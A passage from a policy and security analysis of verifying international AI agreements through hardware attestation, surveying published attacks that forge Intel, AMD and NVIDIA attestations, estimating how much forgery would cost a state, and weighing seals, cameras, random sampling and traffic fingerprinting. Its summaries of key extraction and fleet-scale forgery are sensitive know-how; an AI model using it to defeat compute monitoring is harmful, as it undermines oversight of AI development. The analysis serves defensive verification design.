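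NVIDIA's security processor, like AMD's Secure Processor, relies on a secret fixed at manufacture, and researchers have extracted AMD's. It is not publicly known whether NVIDIA's processor would withstand a similar attack. NVIDIA does not promise that it would, since sophisticated physical attacks are outside its threat model.

### Several GPUs at once

Training a large model takes many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so a TEE confined to one GPU would be of little use for verifying the training. This used to be a limitation. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but its confidential mode supported only one GPU, so they attached a single one to their virtual machine. Surveys can still report such limits after the products have changed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms by their most advanced state in the literature reviewed, and took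 the more conservative view where sources disagreed.

NVIDIA's current documents show that multi-GPU support exists, with differences between generations.

| Generation | GPUs in one protected virtual machine | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One, or all eight in a server | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to eight | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | A whole rack, according to NVIDIA | Protected, according to NVIDIA |

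NVIDIA has announced that the eight-GPU mode for Hopper is generally available and that its attestation also covers the four switches connecting the GPUs. NVIDIA left the links between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. According to a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a physical attacker could compromise data on these links, but this would be hard because equipment that can read NVIDIA's proprietary protocol is scarce, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the user might notice errors or a loss of speed. These are reasonable points about a thief in a cloud data center, but a state could commission the equipment, and in an AI agreement the user who might notice the errors is the Prover.

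An owner who could change data in transit on these links between GPUs might alter a training run while every measurement stayed correct. For a Verifier, this is a greater danger than someone reading the data, which belong to the Prover anyway.

Blackwell closes this gap with encryption hardware in the links. The feature reached customers some time after the chips did. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who could not get the links to work in a protected virtual machine learned that support would come in a later release. The user afterwards confirmed that servers with eight B200s were running with full encryption.

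Confidential mode slows GPUs only slightly when they run a finished model. In NVIDIA's tests of a large language model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, it reduced output by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load. These figures do not cover training. If the slowdown in training is similar, a Prover could hardly object to confidential mode on grounds of speed.

Eight GPUs make up only one server, while a cluster with thousands would consist of hundreds of protected virtual machines. The Verifier would need to establish that these machines belonged to the same training run and that nobody had interfered with the network between them. The Rubin generation extends the protected unit to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the rack runs at close to its unencrypted speed, but this is a product page, not an independent test. Larger units leave the Verifier with fewer attestations to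 connect, but each attestation covers more of the cluster, so a false one does more harm.

### After a certification key leaks

The TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by adding to its revocation lists and asked operators of checking services to make sure their copies dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. Because copies can remain valid for 30 days, a service that had refreshed its list that morning could have kept accepting the bot's forgeries into December. Intel also warned that a sample checking tool supplied with the bot contained an old list and would still accept the forgeries.

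Intel could revoke this key because its holders used it openly, which a Prover would not do. Intel invites anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it, but a Verifier would see nothing wrong with the forgeries.

Revocation also leaves open how the machine itself can become trustworthy again. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's public forum, a user named Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take, and whether a physical audit followed by locking up the machine would be enough. Elod pointed out that the theft might have happened months or years before installation, for example if the processor was second-hand. The forum page shows no reply.

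Intel's documentation describes a procedure that should replace a leaked certification key on servers with more than one processor. On these servers, the certification key derives from platform keys, which the processors generate at random when the machine is first set up. The owner can delete the platform keys by choosing a factory reset in the BIOS settings. At the next start, the processors generate new ones, and the machine has to register with Intel as a new platform. Intel's service checks that every processor is genuine and refuses the registration if Intel has revoked any processor's certificate. Intel presents the reset as a way to recycle hardware, but someone who had stolen the old certification key could not compute the new one from it.

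Resetting a single-processor machine does not change its certification key. Johnson and colleagues explain that this key derives from one fused into the chip, and that Intel keeps a copy of the fused key so that it can issue certificates. The machine gets a new certification key only through TCB recovery. Because Intel's standard data runs a year behind, the stolen key could stay useful for a long time.

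Both methods depend on the owner wanting to keep the key secret. A bank that suspects a theft can reset its server, lock the room and reasonably trust the new key. But a Prover can reset the server to satisfy the Verifier and extract the new key the next day, because the reset doesn't change how the memory is encrypted. The Verifier can trust the new key only if the machine is out of the Prover's reach from the moment of the reset.

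Resets create a further problem for a register of machines. The same processors can be reset repeatedly, and each time Intel treats them as a new platform with new keys. Unless Intel cancels the earlier certificates, a Prover that stole a key before every reset could collect several valid identities for one server, and a Verifier who counted certificates would count several servers. The register would have to list the individual processors and record each reset. Intel's design allows a platform to register with an authority other than Intel's own, so the parties to an agreement could in principle appoint one to keep this record.

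### Hardware and findings of 2026

Two disclosures in 2026 concerned secrets inside the chips. On 31 March a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies, which had announced the Celeron finding in 2024, said he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from Intel's Gemini Lake platform. The name suggests a key that encrypts other keys, and encryption had limited the damage from the 2024 extraction. Intel (2026) replied that the work appeared to extend research it had already addressed. It said the test machines lacked current fixes and a recommended write protection, and that the researchers relied on vulnerabilities dating as far back as 2017. Ordinary customers can protect themselves by installing the fixes, but a Prover with a stock of old machines can leave them unpatched on purpose, so a Verifier would do better to exclude such models altogether.

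The second disclosure, which AMD published in August, was the physical attack on its Secure Processor. AMD fixed the flaw with new firmware, although the attack was out of scope. Intel, however, has ruled out a comparable update for its memory encryption.

Newer connections between CPU and GPU do not remove the weakness either. With suitable processors, Blackwell GPUs can exchange data directly with the virtual machine's protected memory over an encrypted link, which is faster. The link protects the data in transit, but once the data reach main memory, they again depend on the CPU vendor's encryption.

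In November 2025, the month after TEE.fail, Intel published a technical paper on its memory protections, which it revised in April 2026. Intel (2026) describes two modes for SGX and TDX. The basic mode gives partial secrecy against physical attacks but no protection from tampering. The stronger mode, available on some processors, also gives partial protection from tampering by attaching a short check value to every line of memory. The check values take up space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable. Neither mode prevents a physical attacker from replaying old data.

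The paper also advises programmers to mix changing random values into sensitive data each time they write it to memory, so that repeated values no longer look the same. This takes extra storage, and every program that handles secrets would have to do it. It could make keys much harder to steal, but it would not restore the replay protection of the first version of SGX. A Verifier can therefore require the stronger mode where it exists, but cannot close the gap by specifying any of the Intel server processors the paper covers. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory wiring to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

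## How much an attestation proves against a state that owns the machine

Another attack on the memory wiring followed within a year. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, low-cost board that an attacker can install in minutes. The researchers used it to forge Intel TDX attestations on servers with DDR5 memory and to interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers. In the same month, September 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a malicious host can use it to forge valid attestation reports. The attacker must control the server's hypervisor and BIOS (The Hacker News, 2026).

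The table compares these attacks with the earlier ones. "Machines in doubt" are machines that a Verifier would have to question once the break became public, even if the Prover had never tampered with them.

| Case | Access needed | Reported cost | Machines in doubt | Fix on existing chips | Trace of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | The public key only | $20,000 to $40,000 of computing per 2048-bit key | At least a billion chips | Yes, with new firmware and new keys | None in the signature |
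| Foreshadow, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak (2018–2022) | Software; administrator rights for ÆPIC Leak | No special equipment | Unpatched SGX machines of the affected models | Yes, with new microcode and new keys | Unlikely |
| AMD Naples keys (2019) | Modified firmware on the server | No special equipment on some boards | Every Naples chip | No | Perhaps none once the owner restores the firmware |
| TPM-FAIL (2019) | Software | No special equipment | Every TPM of the affected models | Yes, but not for keys already taken | None on the hardware |
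| Voltage attacks on AMD (2021, 2023) | Physical, for a few hours | About $42 to $200 | Naples, Rome and Milan servers; Zen 2 and Zen 3 PCs | No | Perhaps marks on the motherboard |
| BadRAM (2024) | Physical, or administrator rights on some machines | Under $10 | Milan and Genoa servers | Yes, with new firmware | Altered data in the memory module |
| AMD microcode flaw (2025) | Administrator rights | No special equipment | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Yes | Disappears when the power goes off |
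| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access | Under 50 euros | SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | No | None, according to KU Leuven |
| WireTap, TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Up to $1,000 | SGX and TDX servers with DDR4 or DDR5 | No | Slower memory during the attack |
| AMD Milan root secret (2026) | Software, with administrator rights | No special equipment | Every Milan chip | Partial at best | One method writes permanently to the chip |
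| DDRop (2026) | Physical, for minutes | Low | TDX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR5 | Not in the memory encryption | Hard to notice, since memory runs at full speed |
| Mior (2026) | Software, with control of hypervisor and BIOS | No special equipment | AMD EPYC servers with SEV-SNP | Yes, with firmware due in December 2026 | Perhaps an altered BIOS |

An owner has every kind of access in the table. The equipment never cost more than about $1,000, and the one larger expense, for ROCA, was computing time. The last column is the least certain, because most of these researchers wanted to know whether an attack worked, not how an inspector might detect it two years later. The entries with "perhaps" are inferences from the type of access.

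### What one valid attestation is worth

A valid attestation is evidence of compliance only to the extent that a cheating Prover would have struggled to produce it. The usual measure of this is a likelihood ratio:

evidential weight = P(valid attestation if the Prover complies) ÷ P(valid attestation if the Prover cheats)

The Verifier multiplies the earlier odds of compliance by the ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the attestation doesn't change the odds.

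Suppose the Verifier initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the Prover is cheating, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of compliance. Suppose also that an honest Prover's machine passes with probability 0.99, since machines sometimes break down or miss an update. The odds after a valid attestation then depend on how likely a cheating Prover is to get one.

| Chance that a cheat gets a valid attestation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of cheating after a valid attestation | Chance of cheating after a failed one |
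|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9% | 53% |

For the middle row, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or 1.98. The odds of compliance rise from 9:1 to about 18:1, so the chance of cheating falls to about 5 percent.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often a state could forge attestations, and a different starting suspicion would change every percentage. But the example shows how much the result depends on the cheat's chance of success. One attestation almost rules out cheating if that chance is 0.01, but only lowers the Verifier's suspicion from 10 percent to 9 if it is 0.9.

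A failed attestation keeps much more of its weight as evidence, because honest machines rarely fail in this example. Real honest machines may fail more often, because a strict Verifier rejects machines that lack the latest fixes, and motherboard manufacturers have typically needed weeks to supply them. If only 80 percent of honest attestations passed while 90 percent of forged ones did, the ratio would drop below 1, and a valid attestation would slightly raise the probability of cheating, to 11 percent. Strict update rules therefore help only if they are harder for a forger to meet than for an honest operator.

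The example also keeps the starting suspicion fixed, which favors the Prover. A state that knows it can forge attestations has more reason to cheat than one that expects to be caught, so a Verifier who learns of a new break should probably raise both the starting suspicion and the estimated chance of forgery.

A Prover may not need to forge an attestation to cheat. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden examined attested TLS, a protocol meant to assure a client that it has an encrypted connection to a genuine TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could silently divert the connection to a compromised machine, because the protocol checks which software is running but not where the server is. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented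 the diversion. The flaw affected products in use, including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. A Prover could use a similar diversion to show the Verifier a compliant machine while another did the work. Matching each attestation to a register of chips would make this harder, but the Verifier would still have to know that the registered chip was the one doing the training.

### Ten thousand attestations from one chip model

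A large Prover would submit thousands of attestations, but multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence. At 1.98 each, ten attestations would give a combined ratio of about 926 and reduce the calculated chance of cheating from 10 percent to about 0.01 percent. With ten thousand, the calculated chance would be practically zero.

This multiplication is valid only if succeeding at cheating on one attestation doesn't change the chance of succeeding on the next. Chips of one model have the same circuits, run the same firmware and depend on the same certificate authority. A Prover that can forge an attestation for one of them can probably forge attestations for the others.

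Let b be the chance that a cheating Prover has a method that works on every chip of the model. Such a method lets the Prover pass every attestation the Verifier requests, so the chance that a cheating Prover passes them all is at least b, and the likelihood ratio of the whole batch cannot exceed 1/b. If b is 0.5, the limit is 2. Ten thousand valid attestations then leave the chance of cheating at about 5 percent, the same as after one.

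In a correlated failure, one cause defeats many safeguards that seemed separate. The clearest example is ROCA, which came from a single faulty library. Mior and the AMD microcode flaw also had causes common to whole product families. The attacks on memory wiring exploit a weakness common to all the machines, but the Prover has to attack each one separately. How much protection that gives depends on the Prover's staff and time.

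The large batch still has some use because it covers more machines and can expose a careless subsidiary or a dishonest employee who has no way to forge attestations. It cannot make up for doubt about the chip model. A perfect record is not reassuring either, because if honest machines fail 1 percent of the time, the fleet should produce about 100 failures in 10,000.

Repeating a computation on several machines provides less assurance in an AI agreement than in systems with independent operators. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that if several independent operators run the same computation, a single honest one can expose a false result. In an AI agreement, the same Prover controls all the machines, so there may be no honest operator.

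Buying chips from two manufacturers helps less than it would if their weaknesses were independent. With independent, even chances of breaking each brand, a cheat would have a 0.25 chance of breaking both, and the limit on the ratio would rise to 4. But Battering RAM worked against both Intel and AMD. DDRop also affected both, although De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestations only for Intel. Both companies' server memory encryption lacks a way to tell current data from old data, a limitation that De Meulemeester and colleagues trace to the demands of large cloud workloads. The same state laboratory would presumably work on both brands too. A second signature from an NVIDIA GPU doesn't help either if the processor's statement is false.

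### Why confidence in the hardware is hard to establish

The size of b depends on how well the chips resist attacks by their owner. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed six challenges to confidence in the security features of AI chips and applied the same analysis to the CPUs in the cluster. They attributed two of the challenges to past and present practice and considered the other four inherent.

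Secure hardware has a mixed track record. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module, a component dedicated to guarding keys, they had managed to obtain. Experts also said that manufacturers rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff had found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it counted for 2024, and NVIDIA had no program to pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Companies that did pay rarely offered more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw, and a state that wanted such a flaw for itself could easily offer more.

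Determined engineering can make a widely attacked device much harder to break. Baker and colleagues cite the iPhone, whose owners commonly bypassed its start-up protection in the early and mid-2010s. Publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. Apple, however, has the advantage of designing both the phone and its software.

Security also competes with performance. Intel, for example, removed replay protection from its server chips to allow more protected memory. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said it was very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security.

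The supply chain is a harder problem between rival states. The Verifier may distrust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, or the government over either. A hidden flaw added at any of these stages could affect every chip of a model, so b could be high even if nobody had found a mistake in the published design. The designer also normally has the authority to sign firmware updates, so a designer working with the Prover could sign a harmful update that the chip would accept as genuine. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing designs extensively and cutting open a random sample of chips to compare their circuits with the disclosed designs. Even if the circuits matched perfectly, the disclosed design could still contain a backdoor.

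Baker and colleagues also list the environment where the chips operate, since the Prover may control the building and the network. They suggest physical monitoring as a possible remedy.

Finally, manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in finished chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data center GPUs in 2023. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. This figure is only a rough indication of scale because it uses the price of one model and there are many more AI chips now.

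The sum may also overstate the cost of some repairs. In the 2025 attacks, the fault was in the CPU's memory encryption, not the GPU, so a Prover could keep the GPUs and replace the processors in their host servers. At eight GPUs per server, 4 million GPUs would need 500,000 of these servers. But none of the server processors in Intel's paper on memory protection closes the gap, so a Prover could not buy suitable replacements until someone made them.

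Before any of these memory attacks appeared, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not be secure against well-resourced states. They noted that NVIDIA did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical threats. They were more concerned that nobody had tested AI chips in real use thoroughly enough to justify confidence in their security. They were unsure how difficult the chips would be to subvert. If existing hardware had flaws that could not be fixed, they expected that even simple guarantees, such as showing that an evaluator had tested the right model, could take several years to achieve.

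The later cases support the warning for CPUs, since university teams using equipment worth less than $1,000 did what Scher and Thiergart feared a state might do. Their point about testing still stands for the GPU's own signing key, because no known public report describes anyone extracting such a key. A Verifier therefore has good reason to assign a high b to Intel server processors in a building it cannot enter, but little basis for assigning any value to the GPU key.

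Blockchain networks have similarly concluded that attestation alone is not enough. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had entry controls besides attestation or added them.

### Forging across a whole fleet

Secretly falsifying the records of a large fleet takes more than breaking one machine in a laboratory. The Prover would have to obtain many keys, keep its false records consistent for months or years, and rely on everyone involved to stay silent. Ansari makes part of this argument. He divides adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states, and grants that a state could open chips and alter or probe their circuits. But he considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to do this to thousands of chips. He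 therefore thinks the hardware need not be unbreakable, as long as a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors to find.

#### Many keys

Ansari is probably right about opening chips and probing their circuits, but the recent attacks took far fewer resources. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives a time of about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

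A Prover with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, would need keys from only 1,250 servers. At 15 minutes per server, this would take one technician about 310 hours, or 39 eight-hour days. At 45 minutes, it would take 117 days. These figures leave out preparation, failed attempts, and opening and closing each server, and a technician may be slower on average than a research team at its best. Even if the work took four times as long as the 117-day estimate, ten technicians could finish in less than ten weeks. The Prover would have to repeat the work whenever the machines received new keys.

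Software attacks, such as Fabricked and Mior on AMD servers, are even easier to repeat. In both, the genuine chip signs the false report, so the Prover does not need to collect any keys. An owner that manages its servers centrally could presumably apply such an attack to all of them.

Vendors can fix the flaws that software attacks exploit, so a Prover that relied on such an attack would need a new one after each fix, and would have to find it before the Verifier began to require that fix. In 2026 this might not have been difficult. XCA's site lists four attacks, including Mior. AMD dated one part of its Mior fix 12 August, before the researchers published, but according to The Hacker News it planned to give server makers the other part only in December. Until then, a Verifier could not have required the complete fix.

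#### Consistent records

Checking an attestation against other records is a better protection. A forged attestation has to agree with the register of chips, the firmware history, the maintenance records and the hours each chip was available. If the Prover certifies an innocent training run to cover a forbidden one, it may have to produce the resulting model, which must behave as the certificate implies. Training that model would use computing time that the Prover wanted for the forbidden run, although the Prover could prepare by keeping unused models from earlier work. Checks that do not rely on the chips, such as measuring their power use, would give the forger more facts to match.

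The published cases were all demonstrations by people who wanted them known. Nobody has reported maintaining a false account of a data center for a year while a hostile inspectorate compared it with other records, so the cases don't show whether a state could do it. This is the best reason to doubt that a cheat's chance of success is as high as 0.9 over the whole life of an agreement, but it gives little reassurance about a short violation on a few servers.

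#### Silent staff

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls physical attacks "loud". Someone has to buy equipment, get past guards and fingerprint scanners, attach the equipment to a running server and retrieve the data, and more people learn of the attack at each step. The article quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as arguing that a cloud provider would not order theft from its customers, because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business."

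That reasoning works for a cloud company, but a state's own guards would let the attackers in, and technicians already open servers for ordinary maintenance. The state can also classify the project and prosecute anyone who talks. The research teams were small: six people wrote the TEE.fail paper and nine wrote DDRop. A state would need more people to apply the attack across a fleet, though many of them might know only that they were fitting or removing a part. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs are, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

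Some methods of attack require almost no one in the data center. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because one change in the design or at the factory can affect an entire production run. A government might also compel a manufacturer to hand over keys. The Ritual engineer considers this speculative but plausible, and compares it with US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. The US government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. It is unclear whether one could lawfully be used to obtain a processor's keys, but Intel keeps copies of some processor keys so that it can issue certificates.

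Only a state with power over the manufacturer can use this route. The United States could pressure Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, while China could more easily influence a Chinese chipmaker. Each country would therefore have most reason to distrust attestations from the other's domestic chips. American chips in Chinese data centers pose the opposite risk, because the United States might be able to produce false evidence against China.

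#### Evidence of tampering

Ansari's standard requires attacks to leave evidence, and current products do not reliably meet it. Earlier attacks on DDR5 memory had to slow the memory down, which an alert observer might have noticed, but DDRop runs at full speed. An inspector who arrives after the Prover has removed the board might find nothing.

The argument from scale is therefore strongest against a large violation that lasts for months, uses physical attacks and involves many people. For a Prover with such a plan and Intel servers in its own building, a figure nearer 0.5 than 0.9 seems defensible, though it is a judgment. The protection would come mainly from the difficulty of keeping staff silent and records consistent. The Verifier gets little of that protection unless someone questions the staff or compares the records.

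### Undisclosed breaks and the surge in AI-found flaws

All of these estimates are based on published attacks, and a state may know of others. Infineon's faulty keys and AMD's faulty microcode check both existed for years before anyone disclosed the flaws, so a Verifier who assumed during that time that no break existed would have been wrong.

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reported more than 100,000 recorded software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

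Much of what protects an attestation signing key is software, including the AMD Secure Processor's firmware and Intel's attestation enclaves. A state with good AI tools could search this code for flaws and report none of them. The chance that it has an undisclosed way to forge attestations has therefore probably risen, and so has b.

Manufacturers can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, which a state can then no longer use against updated machines. How much this helps depends on how quickly fixes reach the machines and whether the Verifier requires them. A Verifier that relied on Intel's default status data, with its one-year delay, would give the attacker a long time to exploit flaws that had already been fixed. A Prover could also keep old firmware to study, and search each new update for clues to the flaw it repairs.

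The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. At that share, a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws, or some 1,400 in 2026. The figure presumably covers only attacks that somebody noticed. It would not include a Prover forging attestations on its own machines, because there would be no victim to report the intrusion.

The count does not show how many flaws the software contained, because a more thorough search finds more flaws even if the code is no worse. It also does not separate the firmware that handles attestation from other programs, so it cannot be used to calculate a new value for b.

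A doubling in recorded software flaws is even weaker evidence about hardware attacks. The memory attacks of 2025 depended on cheap new equipment, not on a newly found software flaw, and extracting a key from a GPU's fuses would also require physical work on the chip. AI may help engineers plan such work or interpret their measurements, but the doubling is not evidence that anyone has succeeded.

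## What inspectors and independent devices add

A Verifier can make forgery harder with existing chips by limiting the time the Prover spends alone with its machines. The 2025 attacks on server memory and the voltage attacks on AMD chips all required someone to open the machine. If inspectors know that nobody opened a server between two visits, they can largely rule out such attacks for that period. The Verifier can also collect evidence with devices that do not depend on the Prover's chips, so a stolen attestation key would not help the Prover forge that evidence.

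### Seals, cameras and random samples

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with material they cannot watch in person. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors measure the material once, then put it in containers that show whether anyone has opened them, or place it under the agency's own cameras (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). If the seals and recordings show no access, the first measurement still holds at the next visit. This works on a large scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world.

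Inspectors could treat a server the same way. They would open it, look for extra boards, compare its processors with the register, have it generate new keys where the hardware allows this, and seal it. Visits alone would not be enough, because an attacker can install the DDRop board in minutes. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors also install their own cameras inside data centers, pointed at the chips, to confirm that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. They also propose jointly monitoring the entrances that chips pass through, and rate this as feasible in under two years. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar at missile assembly plants. According to Baker, 30 monitors lived near the site and checked what came out.

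A seal does not reveal a software attack such as Mior, which an administrator can carry out without opening the server. It also does not help if the Prover extracted the root secret before the server was sealed, or if the manufacturer kept a copy of the secret.

Honest operators also need to open machines to replace GPUs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs in which about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 a year, or more than one a day. Inspectors would have to supervise these repairs or review them on camera, and a broken seal would not by itself prove cheating.

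Inspectors also have to make sure they are looking at the real machines. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. In the alleged scheme, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for servers that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether equipment works, and to confirm a serial number by having the running chip attest to its identity. For video inspections, where an AI-generated feed could replace the real one, they recommend placing each camera in view of another and asking staff to perform unscripted actions.

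Under a proposal for random return requests, an authority would name particular chips by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy or similar office. The requests are meant to confirm that exported chips are still in the right country, but the parties to an AI agreement could use the same procedure to supply a laboratory with chips to take apart. If the Prover had altered a tenth of its machines, a random sample of 29 would include at least one altered machine about 95 percent of the time. A tear-down can reveal a lasting change, such as a modified circuit, but not a board that the Prover has already removed.

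### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. A tamper-proof one keeps the intruder from gaining anything, for example by erasing its keys when it detects an intrusion. Baker and colleagues consider tamper-proofing technically much harder than tamper evidence. Ansari quotes the designers of one such scheme, who thought that a high standard of physical security could take several years to reach and that early versions might have to compromise.

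Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for agreements between states. Against companies and non-state groups, he thinks the hardware only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance. If a state attacks its own chips, inspectors might find evidence on the enclosure, in a cross-section of the chip, or in a mismatch with the register. He compares this to the IAEA's approach to verification, which aims to detect violations rather than make them physically impossible.

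This argument is convincing for violations that take months, because inspectors have time to find the evidence and other states have time to respond, but it is weaker for short ones. If the Prover opens an enclosure and copies a key, discovering this later does not make the key secret again. The Verifier would have to question every attestation since the last check that found the seal intact, so a longer interval between checks means that one break can put more evidence in doubt. Seals also do not protect against a backdoor added at the factory.

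### Fingerprinting a data center's traffic

Cameras show who touched a machine but not what it computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data center. Every connection to the outside would pass through a device with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable.

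1. The device cleans each packet's header, the part that contains delivery information. Some header fields, such as port numbers, leave the sender a free choice in which the Prover could hide a message, so the device overwrites them with random numbers.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, over a separate optical fiber.
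4. The Prover stores the contents. The Verifier can later pick any hash and require the Prover to send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computation and checks that it produces the same hash.

Neither party can choose the random numbers alone. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

The fiber to the Verifier contains a passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light and gives the Prover an identical copy. The Prover can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Further splitters let the Verifier check the components that the Prover controls. The two sides therefore never have to trust the same processor in the device, and neither has to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to keep a key secret. A Prover that has stolen its own servers' attestation keys still cannot change a hash that the Verifier has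 already received. Both sides can also timestamp the hashes on arrival, which helps to date records.

The Verifier could learn a little from the hashes by guessing a short message, hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month, so they suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, storing a year of traffic from a data center with 100,000 GPUs would require about 22.5 million euros' worth of hard drives, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost.

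#### What the design assumes and leaves out

The design assumes that no data can leave by another route, but the Prover might use a hidden cable, a radio signal, the power line or changes in temperature. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical monitoring against such channels to others, so a network tap depends on the cameras and inspections described above.

The device is meant to keep the results of a forbidden computation from getting out, but it does not stop the computation from running. Cankaya and colleagues do not address how to re-run the work, how to judge whether declared work is allowed, or how to find undeclared data centers. Their design does not limit hidden messages coming in. It is for sites that serve language models to customers, and it still needs testing in practice.

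The largest remaining leak is in the models' answers. Re-running a model does not always reproduce its answer exactly, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and the Prover can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the Prover controls every answer, but it shows how much limiting the leak depends on exact re-runs.

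### How many records to check

The Verifier does not need to check every record. If the Prover has misreported a fraction p of its records and the Verifier picks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks all miss the false records with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 0.1 percent misreporting and 3,200 checks. The chance of missing every false record is then 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the Verifier finds at least one about 96 percent of the time.

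| Share of records misreported | Chance that 3,200 checks find one | Checks needed for 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 32,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 320,000 |

The number of records inspectors must sample to detect a given rate of misreporting barely depends on the total number in a large archive. A small sample can therefore reveal widespread misreporting, which a large hidden training run would probably require, but it is unlikely to catch a single false record.

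The formula assumes that the Prover cannot predict the picks or change its records afterwards, which the hashes prevent, and that a check always recognizes a false record. If a check recognized only half of them, 3,200 checks would succeed about 80 percent of the time. If 0.1 percent of honest records failed to match when re-run, the Verifier would expect about three mismatches in 3,200 checks of a compliant Prover, so it could not treat one mismatch as proof of cheating.

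### Re-running declared work

Baker and colleagues propose running these checks on a "trusted cluster" that both sides secure. The Verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, so the Prover cannot tamper with them. The Prover controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it, so the Verifier cannot take the Prover's models or data.

To check a training run, the Verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. It starts from the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the later one.

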